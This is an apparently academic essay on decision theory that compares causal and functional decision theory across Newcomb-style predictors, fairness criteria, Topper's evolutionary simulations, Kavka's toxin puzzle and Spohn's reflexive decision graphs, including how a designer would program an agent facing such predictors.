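Cohen's claim is easiest to defend with predictors that reward a particular way of reasoning. Arbital describes one, Upsilon, who puts a million dollars in the opaque box only if the agent chooses between "one-boxing" and "two-boxing" by taking whichever comes first in the alphabet. An agent that one-boxes for any other reason finds the box empty. If Upsilon will read the program after installation, a causal designer has a reason to write one that chooses alphabetically. She would want to confine the method to these boxes, since it would do badly almost everywhere else. An agent that used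 it for every decision would also never correct the mistake, because, as Arbital remarks, Alphabetical Decision Theory comes before both Causal and Logical Decision Theory in the alphabet.

The alphabet is only one example. For any program, one can imagine someone who reads an agent's code and pays a fortune if it is exactly that program. A designer who strongly expected to meet such a reader would install it. *On Functional Decision Theory* (Schwarz 2018) gives the opposite case, in which someone sets out to punish followers of functional decision theory by offering them only bad options and worse ones, while offering followers of CDT excellent ones. An engineer who expected this would be wise not to build an agent that follows functional decision theory.

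Yudkowsky is right about the method of selection, since the formula for *r*\* is the same in every environment. But the formula takes the designer's credences as an input, and Cohen is right that different credences can yield almost any program. Their positions are closer if the agent's winnings in each problem depend only on what it does in that problem. Then neither Upsilon nor the demon can arise, and the designer can derive the rule with a cutoff without surveying adversaries. Even then, credences matter within a single problem. A designer who puts the chance of a late scan at 0.05% and another who puts it at 5% would install opposite responses to the same unlabelled pair of boxes.

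### Fair and unfair problems

Supporters of LDT can set such predictors aside as unfair. Yudkowsky and Soares call a problem fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on its behaviour in the dilemma at hand. Newcomb's problem is fair because the predictor fills the box for any agent she expects to one-box, whatever its reasons. It would be unfair if she instead scanned the agent's brain and punished it for following CDT. Yudkowsky and Soares grant that no theory wins in every problem. One of their examples is a mind reader who gives a million dollars to anyone who would two-box in Newcomb's problem, which is Revenge without the boxes. They claim that functional decision theory does at least as well as its rivals in fair problems, and they report that they could not construct an intuitively fair problem in which it loses.

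By this standard Revenge is unfair, because the contents of the box depend on what the agent would do in a different problem. Schwarz doesn't see how this differs from Newcomb's problem. The predictor there favours agents disposed to one-box, just as the demon in Revenge favours agents disposed to two-box, and neither considers why the agents have that disposition.

Arbital gives a wider standard that supports him. Under that standard, functional decision theory counts a problem as fair even if the outcome depends on how the agent would behave in some other situation, as long as it depends on no other feature of the agent's code. Upsilon is unfair by this test because he looks at how the agent reaches its choice. Revenge is fair because the demon looks only at how the agent is disposed to behave. Two statements of the LDT position therefore disagree about whether Revenge is fair.

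Even the narrower standard depends on where one dilemma ends and another begins. If a coin toss decides whether the agent will face the predictor or the demon, and the toss and everything after it count as a single problem, the winnings depend only on the agent's behaviour within that problem. The problem is therefore fair, and the best policy in it is to take both boxes whichever way the coin lands. One commenter on the online post replied that Newcomb's problem can be written out as a complete game, whereas the description of Revenge has to mention another problem by name. That is true of Revenge alone, but the version with the coin toss can be written out in full. The variant with transparent boxes is similar, since an agent finds the second box empty because of what it would have done on finding it full.

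Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge in a footnote that they do not have a precise definition of a fair problem. Their example is a game that punishes anyone who acts as a particular copy of an FDT agent would. The payoff depends only on behaviour, yet the FDT agent always loses, while followers of CDT or EDT may win. They think the right comparison is with a game that punishes acting like a copy of a CDT agent, but they know of no general way to convert a problem designed for one theory into the equivalent problem for another.

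The same difficulty affects a case that Schwarz calls Procreation. A man knows that having children would make his life miserable, and he has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. He would rather exist in misery than not exist. Schwarz argues that if the man follows the same theory, he has children, since he probably wouldn't exist if the theory advised against it. A follower of CDT has no children and lives happily. Son-of-CDT would agree with CDT here, because the father's decision came long before any installation. A commenter objected that the comparison is uneven because only the first man's existence depends on what his own theory recommends. If each man's father had followed the same theory as his son, the follower of CDT would probably never have been born.

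Schwarz notes that causal decision theorists will call Newcomb's problem itself unfair, because the outcome depends on a box's contents, which the agent cannot control when it chooses. He concludes that there is no neutral criterion by which functional decision theory does best across all fair problems.

A designer can leave this dispute unresolved. Fairness is a test for comparing theories, meant to keep a theory from losing credit merely because someone punishes its followers. The designer wants to know what her agent will earn. A million dollars from an unfair demon is worth as much as a million from a fair predictor, so the formula for *r*\* has no term for fairness, and she has to ask how often her agent will meet each of them.

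### Which predictors are common

Schwarz thinks that Revenge is just as far-fetched as Newcomb's problem, and that without more information about the world nobody can say which disposition does better. The best reason to disagree is the predictors' motives. In a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a driver finds someone stranded in the desert and offers a lift in return for $1,000, payable in town. Nobody could enforce the promise, but the driver is good at detecting lies and will leave behind anyone who doesn't mean to pay. A driver with the preferences of the demon in Revenge would pick up only passengers who were going to cheat him. Arbital observes that self-interest explains the behaviour of Parfit's driver, whereas the predictor in Newcomb's problem gives away money for no evident purpose.

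The driver need not be especially perceptive for a disposition to pay to be beneficial. Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, supposes that the driver reads his passenger correctly 70% of the time and that the passenger values survival at $1,000,000. Someone disposed to pay then loses $300,700 on average, while someone disposed not to pay loses $700,000. The driver doesn't read the passenger's face until they meet in the desert, so even according to CDT, anyone who adopted a disposition to pay before setting out would benefit.

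One commenter on Schwarz's post argued that such cases are common in everyday life, because people constantly judge each other's character to decide whom to trust, while vengeful demons are rare. Schwarz replied that this may oversimplify what people want. Real people also care about the other party, their own integrity and their reputation, so a passenger who already wants to keep promises will pay the driver without any special theory of choice. Neither offered figures, but the commenter's argument seems enough to settle a comparison whose result changes at 50.03%. Some people do seek out the untrustworthy, for instance to help them cheat a third party, but to offset those who seek out the trustworthy, they would have to be about as numerous and pay as well.

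In his 2018 essay, Schwarz accepts that problems resembling blackmail and the prisoner's dilemma are common, but says that Newcomb's problem itself practically never comes up. For a world like ours, he would design an agent that follows CDT, cares what happens to others, and is vengeful when blackmailed. An agent that valued the other player's payoff as much as its own would cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma whatever it expected the other to do. It would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, which Schwarz accepts. A critic objected that changing what the agent wants replaces the problem instead of solving it. This is a reasonable complaint about a theory of choice but not about a design, because the designer can still judge the results by her own goals. By that measure, an unconditionally kind agent does worse than a selfish one against a player that always defects, getting 0 instead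 of 1.

### A simulated population

Topper also tested the theories by simulated evolution. In the first of three games, a population of 10,000 agents contained equal numbers of FDT agents, unconditional cooperators and unconditional defectors, who stood in for followers of CDT. In each generation the program paired agents at random 100 times for a prisoner's dilemma. Each agent received 7 for mutual cooperation and 4 for mutual defection, while a lone defector received 10 and its victim 1. Before moving, each agent received a signal of its opponent's type that was right 90% of the time. After each generation the program copied 1% of the agents and removed 1%, with high scorers more likely to be copied and low scorers more likely to be removed. It also gave 0.1% a new type at random.

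The FDT agents cooperated only when the signal identified the opponent as another FDT agent. In the first generation their expected payoff was 6.8 per game, against 6.1 for the defectors and 3.1 for the cooperators, and they went on to dominate the population. They also took over when they started as a small minority, given 1,500 generations, but only with mutation. Without it, the defectors kept their majority of about nine to one. When the signal was right 60% of the time or less, the FDT agents always defected and spread no faster than the defectors. They began to win when it was right about 65% of the time.

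The second game was Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, prizes of $10,000 and $1,000, and a predictor that was right 99% of the time. FDT agents spread so quickly that they had taken over after 200 generations even when the population started with only CDT agents. Topper then drew the prizes and the accuracy at random, keeping the accuracy above 50%, and FDT quickly dominated in three of six runs.

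In the third game, players tried to guess two thirds of the average of everybody's guesses. FDT agents settled at about 78% of the population and CDT agents at 22%. This result is weak evidence about CDT, because Topper's CDT agents ignored one another when they estimated the average, which he concedes makes their behaviour rather shallow. A CDT agent can expect others like it to guess as it does, as long as it denies that its own guess influences theirs.

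Topper's results do not show that FDT would outperform Son-of-CDT. The signals and forecasts in the first two games reveal an agent's type after it is set, so they come after the cutoff. A causal designer adding one agent to the first population would compare 6.8 with 6.1 and install FDT herself.

The simulations also don't provide evidence about how common each kind of predictor is, since Topper chose the games and none of them rewards two-boxers. Suppose a demon replaced the predictor in half of the rounds of the second game, and filled the second box only for agents that would take both boxes if they saw it full. Agents that kept one-boxing in the other rounds would average $5,505, while two-boxers would average $6,000, so two-boxing would spread. An FDT agent that knew about the demon would also take both boxes, so neither type would have an advantage.

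## The toxin puzzle and Spohn's model of an early decision

In the cases so far, a CDT agent wins a predictor's reward by rewriting or otherwise binding itself before the predictor examines it. In *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, Wolfgang Spohn (2012) argues that an agent can win such rewards while following CDT throughout, if it makes its decision early enough. He extends the argument to Newcomb's problem but finds it most convincing in the toxin puzzle, which is about intentions.

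### An intention worth $10,000

Gregory Kavka introduced the puzzle in *The Toxin Puzzle* (1983), where a billionaire offers a million dollars for forming an intention. In Spohn's version, a scientist approaches the agent one evening with a glass of toxin. Anyone who drinks it feels awful for a few hours and then recovers completely. The scientist will pay $10,000 if, by midnight, the agent has formed the intention to drink the toxin at noon the next day. She checks this with an imaginary brain scanner. The payment depends only on the scanner's reading, so by noon the agent either has the money or has lost it, and is free not to drink the toxin.

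Suppose the agent would pay $1,000 to avoid being sick. The possible results are then:

| | Scanner found the intention | Scanner found no intention |
|---|---|---|
| Drink | $9,000 | −$1,000 |
| Don't drink | $10,000 | $0 |

At noon the agent does better by not drinking, whichever column it is in. It can foresee this in the evening, so it expects not to drink, and it is hard to see how it could sincerely intend to do something it expects not to do. Pretending won't help, because the scanner detects whether the intention is real.

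Kavka rules out the obvious ways around the difficulty. The agent may not sign a contract that costs it all its wealth if it doesn't drink, hire a hitman to enforce the plan, have a hypnotist implant the intention, or arrange to forget the relevant facts. Kavka grants that a promise to itself could help, but only if the agent were one of those strange people who take pride in never releasing themselves from such promises.

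Philosophers of action usually take the puzzle to reveal a limit on the intentions a person can form by deliberating. Rudy-Hiller (2019) notes in *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?* that they disagree about what the limit is. One candidate is Michael Bratman's Linking Principle (included in a set of MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes), which rules out forming an intention that one already believes one should rationally revise when the time comes to act. David Gauthier argued instead that if it is rational to form the intention, it is also rational to drink. Levy replies in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle* that a rational intention to drink does not make drinking rational.

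### Decisions as causes

An ordinary causal model of a choice has nodes for acts and nodes for events. For the toxin puzzle, it looks like this:

```
scanner reading → reward

drinking → sickness
```

No path leads from drinking to the reading. If *p* is the agent's credence that the scanner found the intention, then

$$EU(\text{drink}) = 10{,}000\,p - 1{,}000$$

$$EU(\text{don't drink}) = 10{,}000\,p$$

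According to CDT, not drinking is better than drinking by $1,000. But the graph has no node for the intention, although the offer depends on it. Spohn therefore adds a third kind of node, the decision. By a decision he means an entire state of mind, consisting of the beliefs and desires that lead the agent to choose an act. In an earlier paper on game theory, Spohn translates "intending to drink" as being in a decision situation in which drinking is the best act.

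A decision causes the act it settles, and may also cause other things, such as the scanner's reading. Spohn calls a graph with decision nodes a reflexive decision graph, because an agent that uses it is thinking about the causes of its own acts. Adding probabilities and utilities turns the graph into a reflexive decision model. Spohn complains that most of the literature uses "decision node" for the node representing the act, which hides the difference between deciding to drink and drinking.

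Spohn says his whole argument depends on decisions having effects that do not pass through acts. He thinks such effects are common, even though the scanner is a fantasy. People infer what others intend from their faces, gestures and emotions before anyone has acted. His *Application for a Koselleck Projekt*, a proposal for research funding, contrasts the natural world, which responds almost exclusively to what people do, with the social world, which also responds to their states of mind. Parfit's driver, who reads a stranded passenger's face before offering a lift, is responding to a decision.

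The decision could go in two places in the graph. If the agent doesn't decide until it stands before the glass at noon, the graph is

```
scanner reading → reward

decision → drinking → sickness
```

If the agent decides in the evening, the graph is

```
reward ← scanner reading ← decision → drinking → sickness
```

When the agent decides late, the reading is already in the past, so the agent should decide not to drink, as in the ordinary model. When the agent decides early, the decision is a common cause of the reading and the act. Spohn argues that only the graph with the early decision fits the offer, because the scientist asked the agent to decide by midnight.

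### What each decision is worth

With an early decision and a perfect scanner, deciding to drink is worth $9,000, which is the $10,000 prize minus the cost of being sick, while deciding not to drink is worth nothing. The agent therefore decides to drink, and does so at noon. It cannot plan to get the full $10,000 that the table lists for being paid without drinking, because any decision that produces the right scanner reading also causes the agent to drink.

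The scanner need not be perfect. If it is right with probability *a* about either decision, then

$$EU(\text{decide to drink}) = 10{,}000\,a - 1{,}000$$

$$EU(\text{decide not to drink}) = 10{,}000\,(1-a)$$

Deciding to drink is better if the scanner is right more than 55% of the time. Wapner (2024), in *Mathematizing the Toxin Puzzle*, reports estimates that current lie detection is 70% to 80% accurate. At 75% accuracy, deciding to drink is worth $6,500 and deciding not to is worth $2,500, and the agent should accept any sickness that costs it less than $5,000.

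An agent can fully decide to drink the toxin and still fail to, because, as Spohn mentions, its throat may revolt. If this happens one time in ten, the expected cost of the sickness falls to $900 and the decision is worth $9,100. In the earlier paper, Spohn adds that the scientist should still count the intention as genuine, even if she foresees the failure. But if the agent merely hopes that its body will refuse the toxin, it does not genuinely intend to drink, and the scientist is right to withhold the money.

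A CDT designer would reach the same figures differently. If she can install a program before midnight and the scanner will read it, installing one that drinks the toxin is worth $9,000 and installing one that doesn't is worth nothing. The decision in Spohn's model plays the same role as the designer's installation of the program.

### Removing the decision from the graph

The calculation above compares decisions, whereas CDT usually compares acts. Spohn wants to show that the two comparisons agree, so he converts the reflexive graph back into an ordinary one with no decision node, in two steps.

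Reduction removes a node from a causal graph but keeps the connections that ran through it. If a storm delays a train and the delay makes a passenger miss a meeting, removing the delay leaves an arrow from the storm to the missed meeting. If the removed node was a common cause of two others, reduction draws an arrow from the earlier of the two to the later. For example, falling air pressure makes a barometer drop and then brings rain. A graph without the pressure has an arrow from the barometer to the rain, because the two are still correlated and nothing else in the graph explains the correlation. An arrow in a reduced graph can therefore mean that one thing causes another, or only that the two have a common cause outside the graph.

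Truncation then deletes every arrow that leads into an act. This is the same cut that Pearl's *do* operator makes.

Applied to the graph with the early decision, the usual rule of reduction gives an unhelpful result. The reading comes at midnight and the drinking at noon, so removing the decision yields

```
reward ← scanner reading → drinking → sickness
```

Truncation deletes the arrow into drinking. This leaves the ordinary graph, on which not drinking is the better choice, and removes the connection that made the early decision worthwhile.

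Spohn therefore modifies the rule. When the removed node is the agent's decision, the arrows between the act and the decision's other effects must all start at the act, even if they then run backwards in time:

```
reward ← scanner reading ← drinking → sickness
```

No arrow leads into drinking, so truncation changes nothing. The chance of a favourable reading is now *a* if the agent drinks and 1 − *a* if it doesn't, and the values of the two acts equal those of the two decisions. With a perfect scanner, drinking is worth $9,000 and not drinking is worth nothing.

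The arrow from drinking to the reading looks like backward causation, which Spohn calls absurd. He describes it as a "shadow arrow" that reflects a decision that caused both the reading and the act. In the full reflexive graph, every arrow is causal and runs forwards in time.

He modifies the rule because the timing of an effect should not affect how the graph treats it. Suppose the scanner takes its picture at midnight, but a slow computer doesn't deliver the verdict until one o'clock the next afternoon. In a graph that shows only the verdict, the usual rule would draw an arrow from drinking to the verdict, because the drinking comes first. Truncation would not remove this arrow, so drinking would be the better choice according to the graph. With a faster computer, the same rules would make not drinking the better choice. But the decision causes the verdict in both cases, and the computer's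 speed is irrelevant to whether the toxin is worth drinking.

This argument shows that fast and slow computers call for the same treatment, but not which treatment is right, since deleting the arrow in both cases would also treat them alike. Spohn keeps the arrow because he thinks the ordinary graph should retain the information that the decision is a common cause. Someone who thinks an agent should consider only what the act itself brings about will want that information removed. The modified rule therefore expresses Spohn's view that the effects of deciding count in favour of the act decided on, and cannot independently support that view.

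### What the agent knows about its own decision

Spohn places four further conditions on reflexive models, but only two of them matter for the toxin puzzle. One is self-knowledge. At the time of the first decision in the model, the agent knows which decision situation it is in. If δ₀ stands for that situation, then

$$p(\delta_0) = 1$$

The agent may not have foreseen the situation, and may later forget it. The philosopher Ellery Eells introduced this condition in 1982, and it explains why Spohn's agent doesn't behave like a simple follower of EDT. Some defenders of EDT point out that in the smoking lesion case, an agent that already knows its own desires has no reason to abstain from smoking.

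The graphs lead to the same answer. Removing the decision to smoke leaves an arrow from the lesion to smoking, and truncation deletes that arrow, so smoking and cancer are independent. The modified rule preserves only connections that start with the decision, so there is no shadow arrow from the act to a cause further back, such as the lesion.

The other condition that matters for the puzzle deals with a circularity. The full model is supposed to represent the agent's situation, δ₀, but it also contains a node for that situation, and it cannot contain itself. Spohn therefore identifies δ₀ with a smaller model, the one that remains after reduction by the first decision node and truncation. This smaller model contains everything the agent needs to choose. The full model adds only the agent's belief that it is in δ₀ and whatever follows from that belief, such as that it will drink the toxin.

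Leaving these beliefs out of δ₀ fits the principle, which Spohn has defended since the 1970s, that an agent's probabilities for its own acts have no role in choosing among them. The agent ranks the acts by what it expects to follow from each, regardless of how likely it thinks it is to perform them.

One technical difficulty remains. An agent that is certain of its decision is also practically certain to drink. It then has no well-defined probability for what the scanner shows if it doesn't drink, and it needs one to compare the two acts. Spohn acknowledges this in a footnote to the earlier paper. He says a method he uses elsewhere in that paper would correct the problem, but he doesn't apply it here.

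### One decision for each act

In the evening, the agent might wonder whether it will reconsider at noon. In Spohn's reflexive models, every act has exactly one decision as its cause. This rules out a graph that represents the possibility with two decisions about drinking, an early one that the scanner detects and a late one that determines whether the agent drinks.

He accepts that people do decide twice. A woman may honestly promise to marry a man and two weeks later decide just as firmly not to, and an observer can record both decisions. But the model represents the agent's own view at the time of deciding, and from that view, an agent that foresees a second decision about the same act has not yet made the first. By this standard, an agent that plans to collect the money and reconsider at noon never had the intention, so the scanner will not find it.

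Spohn rejects several stricter rules. A decision can come well before its act, since people often go to bed with a plan and carry it out in the morning, or settle on a holiday months ahead. A single decision can also fix a whole series of acts, so each act does not need its own.

If an agent can decide early, it also has to choose when to decide. In the toxin puzzle, deciding in the evening is worth $9,000, and waiting until noon is worth nothing, because a perfect scanner finds no intention in an agent that is still undecided. Spohn concludes that the agent should decide early. He connects this with the philosopher Edward McClennen's distinction between sophisticated and resolute choice. A sophisticated agent predicts what it will later choose and does the best it can now given that prediction, while a resolute agent settles its present and future acts together. Spohn thinks both kinds of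 choice fit into one theory and differ only in where the decision node is placed. But a reflexive model takes the position of the node as given, so it does not yet represent the choice of when to decide. Spohn later took up this question under the name "commissive rationality" in his research project at the University of Konstanz, *Reflexive Decision & Game Theory*.

Models with several decisions raise a harder problem, because the agent's beliefs and desires may change between decisions. In 2012 Spohn wrote that he did not know the correct general rule for such models and thought that nobody did. This did not affect the toxin puzzle, which has one decision and one act. In *Reflective choice*, Spohn (2025) proposed a general rule that depends on how favourably the agent regards each change it might undergo.

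An agent can use the graph with the early decision only if it does not foresee a second decision. An agent that runs a fresh CDT calculation before every act, and knows that it does, can predict in the evening that it will calculate again at noon and decide not to drink. It would be wrong about itself if it adopted that graph. Spohn's advice therefore applies only to an agent that can decide in the evening and not calculate again.

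### What being decided demands

For Spohn, being decided includes intending to keep to the decision until the time comes and refusing to reconsider it. It even excludes the thought that one might reconsider. In the earlier paper, Spohn calls the ability to keep to a decision "commitment power" and says that some situations require more of it than others. Ulysses knew he would need superhuman power to resist the song of the Sirens, so he was wise to have himself bound to the mast. Drinking the toxin takes some courage, but Spohn thinks an ordinary person could do it. He concedes that there is no sharp line between a weak intention and none at all, and that the scanner could not draw one.

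Some critics doubt that people can do this. One commenter on *Reflexive decision theory is an unsolved problem*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objected that an earlier decision is only a suggestion to one's later self, who still has to choose whether to follow it. Another replied that he often does things because he decided to earlier. He described pausing on a journey of 100 miles until his determination to finish overcame his fatigue. The critic answered that he had made the real decision during the pause. The example shows that an earlier decision can influence a later one. But Spohn's model requires an agent that doesn't weigh the options again, and someone who pauses until determination overcomes fatigue may well be weighing them.

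The participant who described the journey also argued that the thought experiment is inconsistent, because the scanner can detect the intention at midnight only if the matter is settled by then, while the usual argument against drinking requires it to still be open at noon. That seems too strong. The scanner only has to detect the agent's state at midnight, and Spohn allows that an agent may be decided and later change its mind. But the participant did identify the question the puzzle depends on, which is whether an agent can be in a settled state at midnight while knowing what it will face at noon.

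For software, the state is easy to describe. A third participant in the discussion sketched a program that first checks its memory for a stored decision about the problem it faces. If it finds one, it carries out that decision. Otherwise, it runs its usual decision theory. Such an agent can store "drink" in the evening and drink at noon without comparing its options. A scanner that reads its memory and code can find both the stored decision and the rule for carrying it out. The critic accepted that the program works but said he had been talking about humans.

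A stored decision is not enough if other parts of the program can change it. Suppose a routine that follows CDT and can access the memory runs at 11 a.m. The scanner has already taken its reading, so the routine calculates that erasing the decision saves $1,000 and costs nothing. A scanner that could read the code at midnight would predict the erasure and detect no intention. To be decided in Spohn's sense, the agent must keep the stored decision inaccessible to any process that would re-evaluate it.

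The lookup also has to recognise the problem when it arrives. Suppose the program stores its decision under an exact description of the evening's offer, and the scientist serves the toxin in a cup instead of a glass. A person would see that the offer is the same, but the program may find no match. It would then run its usual decision theory and decide not to drink.

People also have an advantage when something unexpected happens, because they can notice a problem that a designer would have to think of in advance. Spohn allows that it may be reasonable to reconsider if a fact emerges that the agent would never have imagined. The end of the scan is not such a fact, since the agent knew in the evening that it would be over by noon. A designer has to express this difference in code. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the scientist has brought the wrong liquid, which would do $2,000,000 worth of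 harm but which the agent could recognize by its smell. Programming the agent to drink whatever is in the glass has an expected value of −$10,990. Programming it to drink only if the smell is right has an expected value of $9,010, as long as the scanner still counts the agent as intending to drink the toxin. This exception doesn't involve a second decision, because the program settles in the evening what the agent will do in either case.

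An agent that can write to a protected memory can store its decision there. Storing the decision is an act, and the scanner's reading is one of its effects, so ordinary CDT already values it at $9,000. The agent can therefore see the value of deciding early without a new kind of node. A person who cannot bind himself this way has to rely on his resolve.

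## Spohn's argument for one-boxing, applied to a programmed agent

Spohn argues in the same 2012 paper that Newcomb's problem and the toxin puzzle share a causal structure, so a follower of CDT should take one box. He argues this even though the scientist in the toxin puzzle asks the agent to decide early, while in Newcomb's problem nobody asks the agent for anything until the boxes are on the table and the forecast is complete. Spohn had been an ardent two-boxer since 1976. When two-boxers end up poorer than one-boxers, they usually say that they can't help it if the predictor rewards irrationality. Spohn writes that this answer had come to sound self-pitying to him.

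### Two candidates for the common cause

The predictor's success needs an explanation. The act doesn't cause the forecast, because the forecast comes first, and the forecast doesn't cause the act, because the agent doesn't know what it was. According to a principle associated with the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, two things that are correlated in this way must have a common cause. In 1982 Ellery Eells therefore assumed a hidden cause, whatever it might be, that influences both the forecast and the agent's decision:

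```
forecast ← hidden cause → decision → act
```

The hidden cause can affect the act only through the decision, so an agent that knows its own beliefs and desires learns nothing more about the hidden cause from its act. It assigns the same probability *p* to the box being full whichever act it considers, and two-boxing is better by $1,000. Spohn accepts this reasoning for Eells's graph.

He suggests, however, that the common cause may be the decision itself:

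```
forecast ← decision → act
```

At 99% accuracy, deciding to one-box is then worth $990,000 and deciding to two-box is worth $11,000, the same as the corresponding programs were worth before an 8am scan. The agent decides to one-box and carries out that decision when it reaches the boxes. The agent's decision affects the forecast in Spohn's graph but not in Eells's.

### Three stories about smoking

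Spohn counts this reasoning as causal, although it may look evidential because the agent treats its act as evidence about a forecast that the act cannot influence. He uses three stories to explain his view.

In the true story, smoking causes lung cancer, so one shouldn't smoke. The second is the smoking lesion problem, with a gene that causes the desire to smoke in place of the lesion. It has the structure of Eells's graph, and Spohn advises a person with the desire to go ahead and smoke. In the third story the desire to smoke itself causes cancer, by some route that doesn't involve smoking:

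```
cancer ← desire → smoking
```

Spohn thinks a rational person who knew this would not smoke, and would not even want to. If smoking is again worth $1,000 and escaping cancer $1,000,000, a desire to smoke that raised the risk of cancer by just one percentage point would cost $10,000 and bring at most $1,000.

Smoking is evidence of cancer in all three stories, but Spohn advises against it only in the two where the act or the state of mind behind it causes the disease. He holds that correlations don't matter except where the decision is the common cause. He also argues that two-boxing can't define CDT, because Eells recommended two-boxing and philosophers still classify Eells's theory as evidential.

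The third story assumes that the person can still choose whether to have the desire. If someone wakes up with the craving, it has already triggered whatever harm it does, and they gain nothing by not smoking. Most people have only limited control over what they want. A designer who writes an agent's goals has much more control, and if she knew that merely having a certain goal would do damage, she would have an ordinary causal reason to leave it out.

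### Committed before hearing of the boxes

Spohn raises an objection to his own account. In the usual telling of Newcomb's problem, the agent first hears of the boxes when standing in front of them, so it seems able to decide only then, after the forecast. He replies that deliberating late doesn't imply deciding late. Perhaps the agent was committed to one-boxing all along and discovers this by deliberating. People have many beliefs they have never thought about, such as that there are no polar bears in Africa, and Spohn thinks many commitments are similar. He concedes that this sounds strange and may be the weak part of his account of Newcomb's problem, but insists it is the only one.

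The comparison with beliefs makes it plausible that a person can have a settled response to a question nobody has asked, but it doesn't show what that response is. Robert Nozick, quoted in Poellinger's *Concrete Causation* (2012), put the problem to many people and found them almost evenly divided. If deliberation reveals old commitments, about half of those people would discover a commitment to two-boxing. Spohn himself would have had that commitment for more than twenty years, and a good predictor who studied him in 1990 would have left the opaque box empty.

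Spohn adds that an agent is decided early enough "simply by being rational", and that the predictor presumably observes this rationality. But one-boxing is rational in his model only if the decision influenced the forecast, so the agent must have been committed before the forecast was made. An agent can therefore endorse a commitment it already has, but it can't acquire one in time by reasoning at the boxes. Discovering an old commitment there gives it good news about the opaque box but doesn't change the contents.

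Viger, Hoefer and Viger (2019), in *The philosopher's paradox*, offer what they call a friendly amendment, which treats a decision as a process that begins when the predictor interviews the player and ends when she takes the boxes. The common cause is the first stage of this process, so the player needn't have made up her mind before the interview. She may change her mind several times afterwards, as long as the predictor can foresee how the process will end.

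They compare the process to a golf swing. The follow-through comes after the ball has left the club, so a golfer with a sore shoulder might reason that she can safely stop swinging on contact. But if she plans to stop, she will swing differently before contact and hit one bad shot after another. In the same way, they argue, a player who plans to change her mind after the interview will already seem different to the predictor.

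This is a good description of people who can't separate the two halves of a plan, but software can separate them. A designer could write one routine that runs until the scan is over and another that then takes both boxes. This program will fool a predictor that reads only the first routine, but not one that reads the whole program. So for a programmed agent, the connection between forecast and act depends on which parts of the code the predictor can read.

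### The code as the decision

Commitment without reflection is much less strange in a program than in a person. A calculator's workings determine its answer to a sum that nobody has entered, and a deterministic program likewise has a fixed response to boxes it has never been presented with. MacDermott and colleagues describe an agent that knows its source code will produce the same policy for itself and its opponent, but can learn what that policy does only by deciding how to act.

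But a program that runs CDT has also been committed all along, to taking both boxes. The important question is how the agent came to be committed to taking one box or both. If its designer chose the code, writing the code is the decision in Spohn's sense, because it causes the later act and may also influence the forecast. Spohn doesn't discuss this application, but one can work it out using his graphs.

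Suppose that a designer writes the code on Tuesday and the agent meets the boxes on Thursday. If the predictor reads the code on Wednesday, Spohn's graph applies:

```
forecast ← code → act
```

The designer should write one-boxing. If the predictor instead studied the designer on Monday, before she had decided what to write, the graph is

```
forecast ← designer's state on Monday → code → act
```

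This case fits Eells's graph, with the designer's state on Monday as the hidden cause. She should therefore program the agent to two-box, for the same reason as after a 6am scan. Eells and Spohn each describe one of the two predictors correctly, and the line between the two predictors is the cutoff that results when the designer uses CDT to choose a program.

The predictor's accuracy doesn't reveal which graph applies. Sjölander draws a causal model of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor has two kinds of information. Some of it, such as the agent's age, sex and education, may influence which decision theory the agent follows. The rest, such as eye movements, body language and neural activity, may be influenced by the theory. Let Δ be the amount by which the probability of a two-boxing forecast would rise if someone switched the agent from a theory that one-boxes to CDT. Sjölander shows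 that CDT earns more on average if

$$\Delta < \frac{1{,}000}{1{,}000{,}000} = 0.1\%$$

A predictor that relied entirely on background facts could be 99% accurate with a Δ of zero. For a program, these might include the developer's name and the year of release.

*When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) considers a predictor that knows even less about the individual. It estimates the proportion of one-boxers in a population, such as all the adults in Toronto, and fills the box or leaves it empty accordingly. The paper argues that CDT is right to recommend two-boxing here, and for the right reason. Spohn's model gives the same result, because one person's decision barely affects the proportion. But if the population is a million machines that will all run a designer's code, and the predictor samples them after she has written it, her decision determines the proportion, so she should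 program them to one-box.

### Whether an earlier commitment removes the cutoff

So far the decision has been the writing of the code. But the designer might herself have been committed all along. Suppose that by Monday morning she had settled what she would write, and that the predictor studied her on Monday afternoon. Her resolve then influenced both the forecast and the code, so Spohn's graph applies again, one step further back. The table shows the better choice for each place where the decision might lie:

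| Where the decision lies | Predictor studied the designer on Sunday | Predictor studied the designer on Monday afternoon | Predictor read the code on Wednesday |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's choice on Thursday | Two-box | Two-box | Two-box |
| The writing of the code on Tuesday | Two-box | Two-box | One-box |
| The designer's resolve on Monday morning | Two-box | One-box | One-box |

An earlier commitment moves the cutoff back but doesn't remove it, because a predictor could always have based its prediction on something even earlier, such as the designer's education. The cutoff would disappear only if the decision came before anything anyone could use to predict it.

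Moving the cutoff back also requires that nobody reconsiders the decision before the agent is programmed. A designer who follows CDT and reconsiders on Tuesday can no longer affect Monday's forecast, so she can gain $1,000 by adding an exception for predictors who studied her on Monday. A good predictor will foresee this and leave the box empty. The bottom row of the table therefore applies only to a designer who can treat Tuesday's programming as carrying out a decision she has already made.

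Viger and colleagues also want their account to cover predictions made in the remote past. They maintain that such a predictor foresees a causal chain that ends in the player's choice, and that the common cause lies far back in that chain. Only the end of the chain consists of the player's thoughts and intentions. But a common cause that existed before the player did isn't her decision, or even the first stage of it. It corresponds to the hidden cause in Eells's graph, for which Spohn's own rules recommend two-boxing. The amendment is therefore consistent with Spohn's account when the predictor interviews the player, but not when the prediction was made in the remote past.

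The difference also appears in Viger and colleagues' case of a contestant who falls ill after her interview and is replaced by a friend. They agree that the friend should take both boxes, because the predictor never examined her. An agent that rewrites itself after a scan resembles the friend, since its new program didn't exist when the scan took place. But if the predictor foresaw the rewriting, the chain from scan to choice is unbroken, and by their reasoning the new program should one-box, whereas by Spohn's it should two-box if the rewriting was the decision.

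### Policy-based causal decision theory

Barnett, in *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, an Oxford thesis, proposes a theory that gives the decision a definite physical location. On policy-based causal decision theory, an agent facing problem *D* ranks each act *a* by what would follow from being the kind of agent that takes *a* in *D*:

$$EU(a)=\sum_{o} P\left(o \mid do(\text{Policy}=\pi_{D,a})\right)U(o)$$

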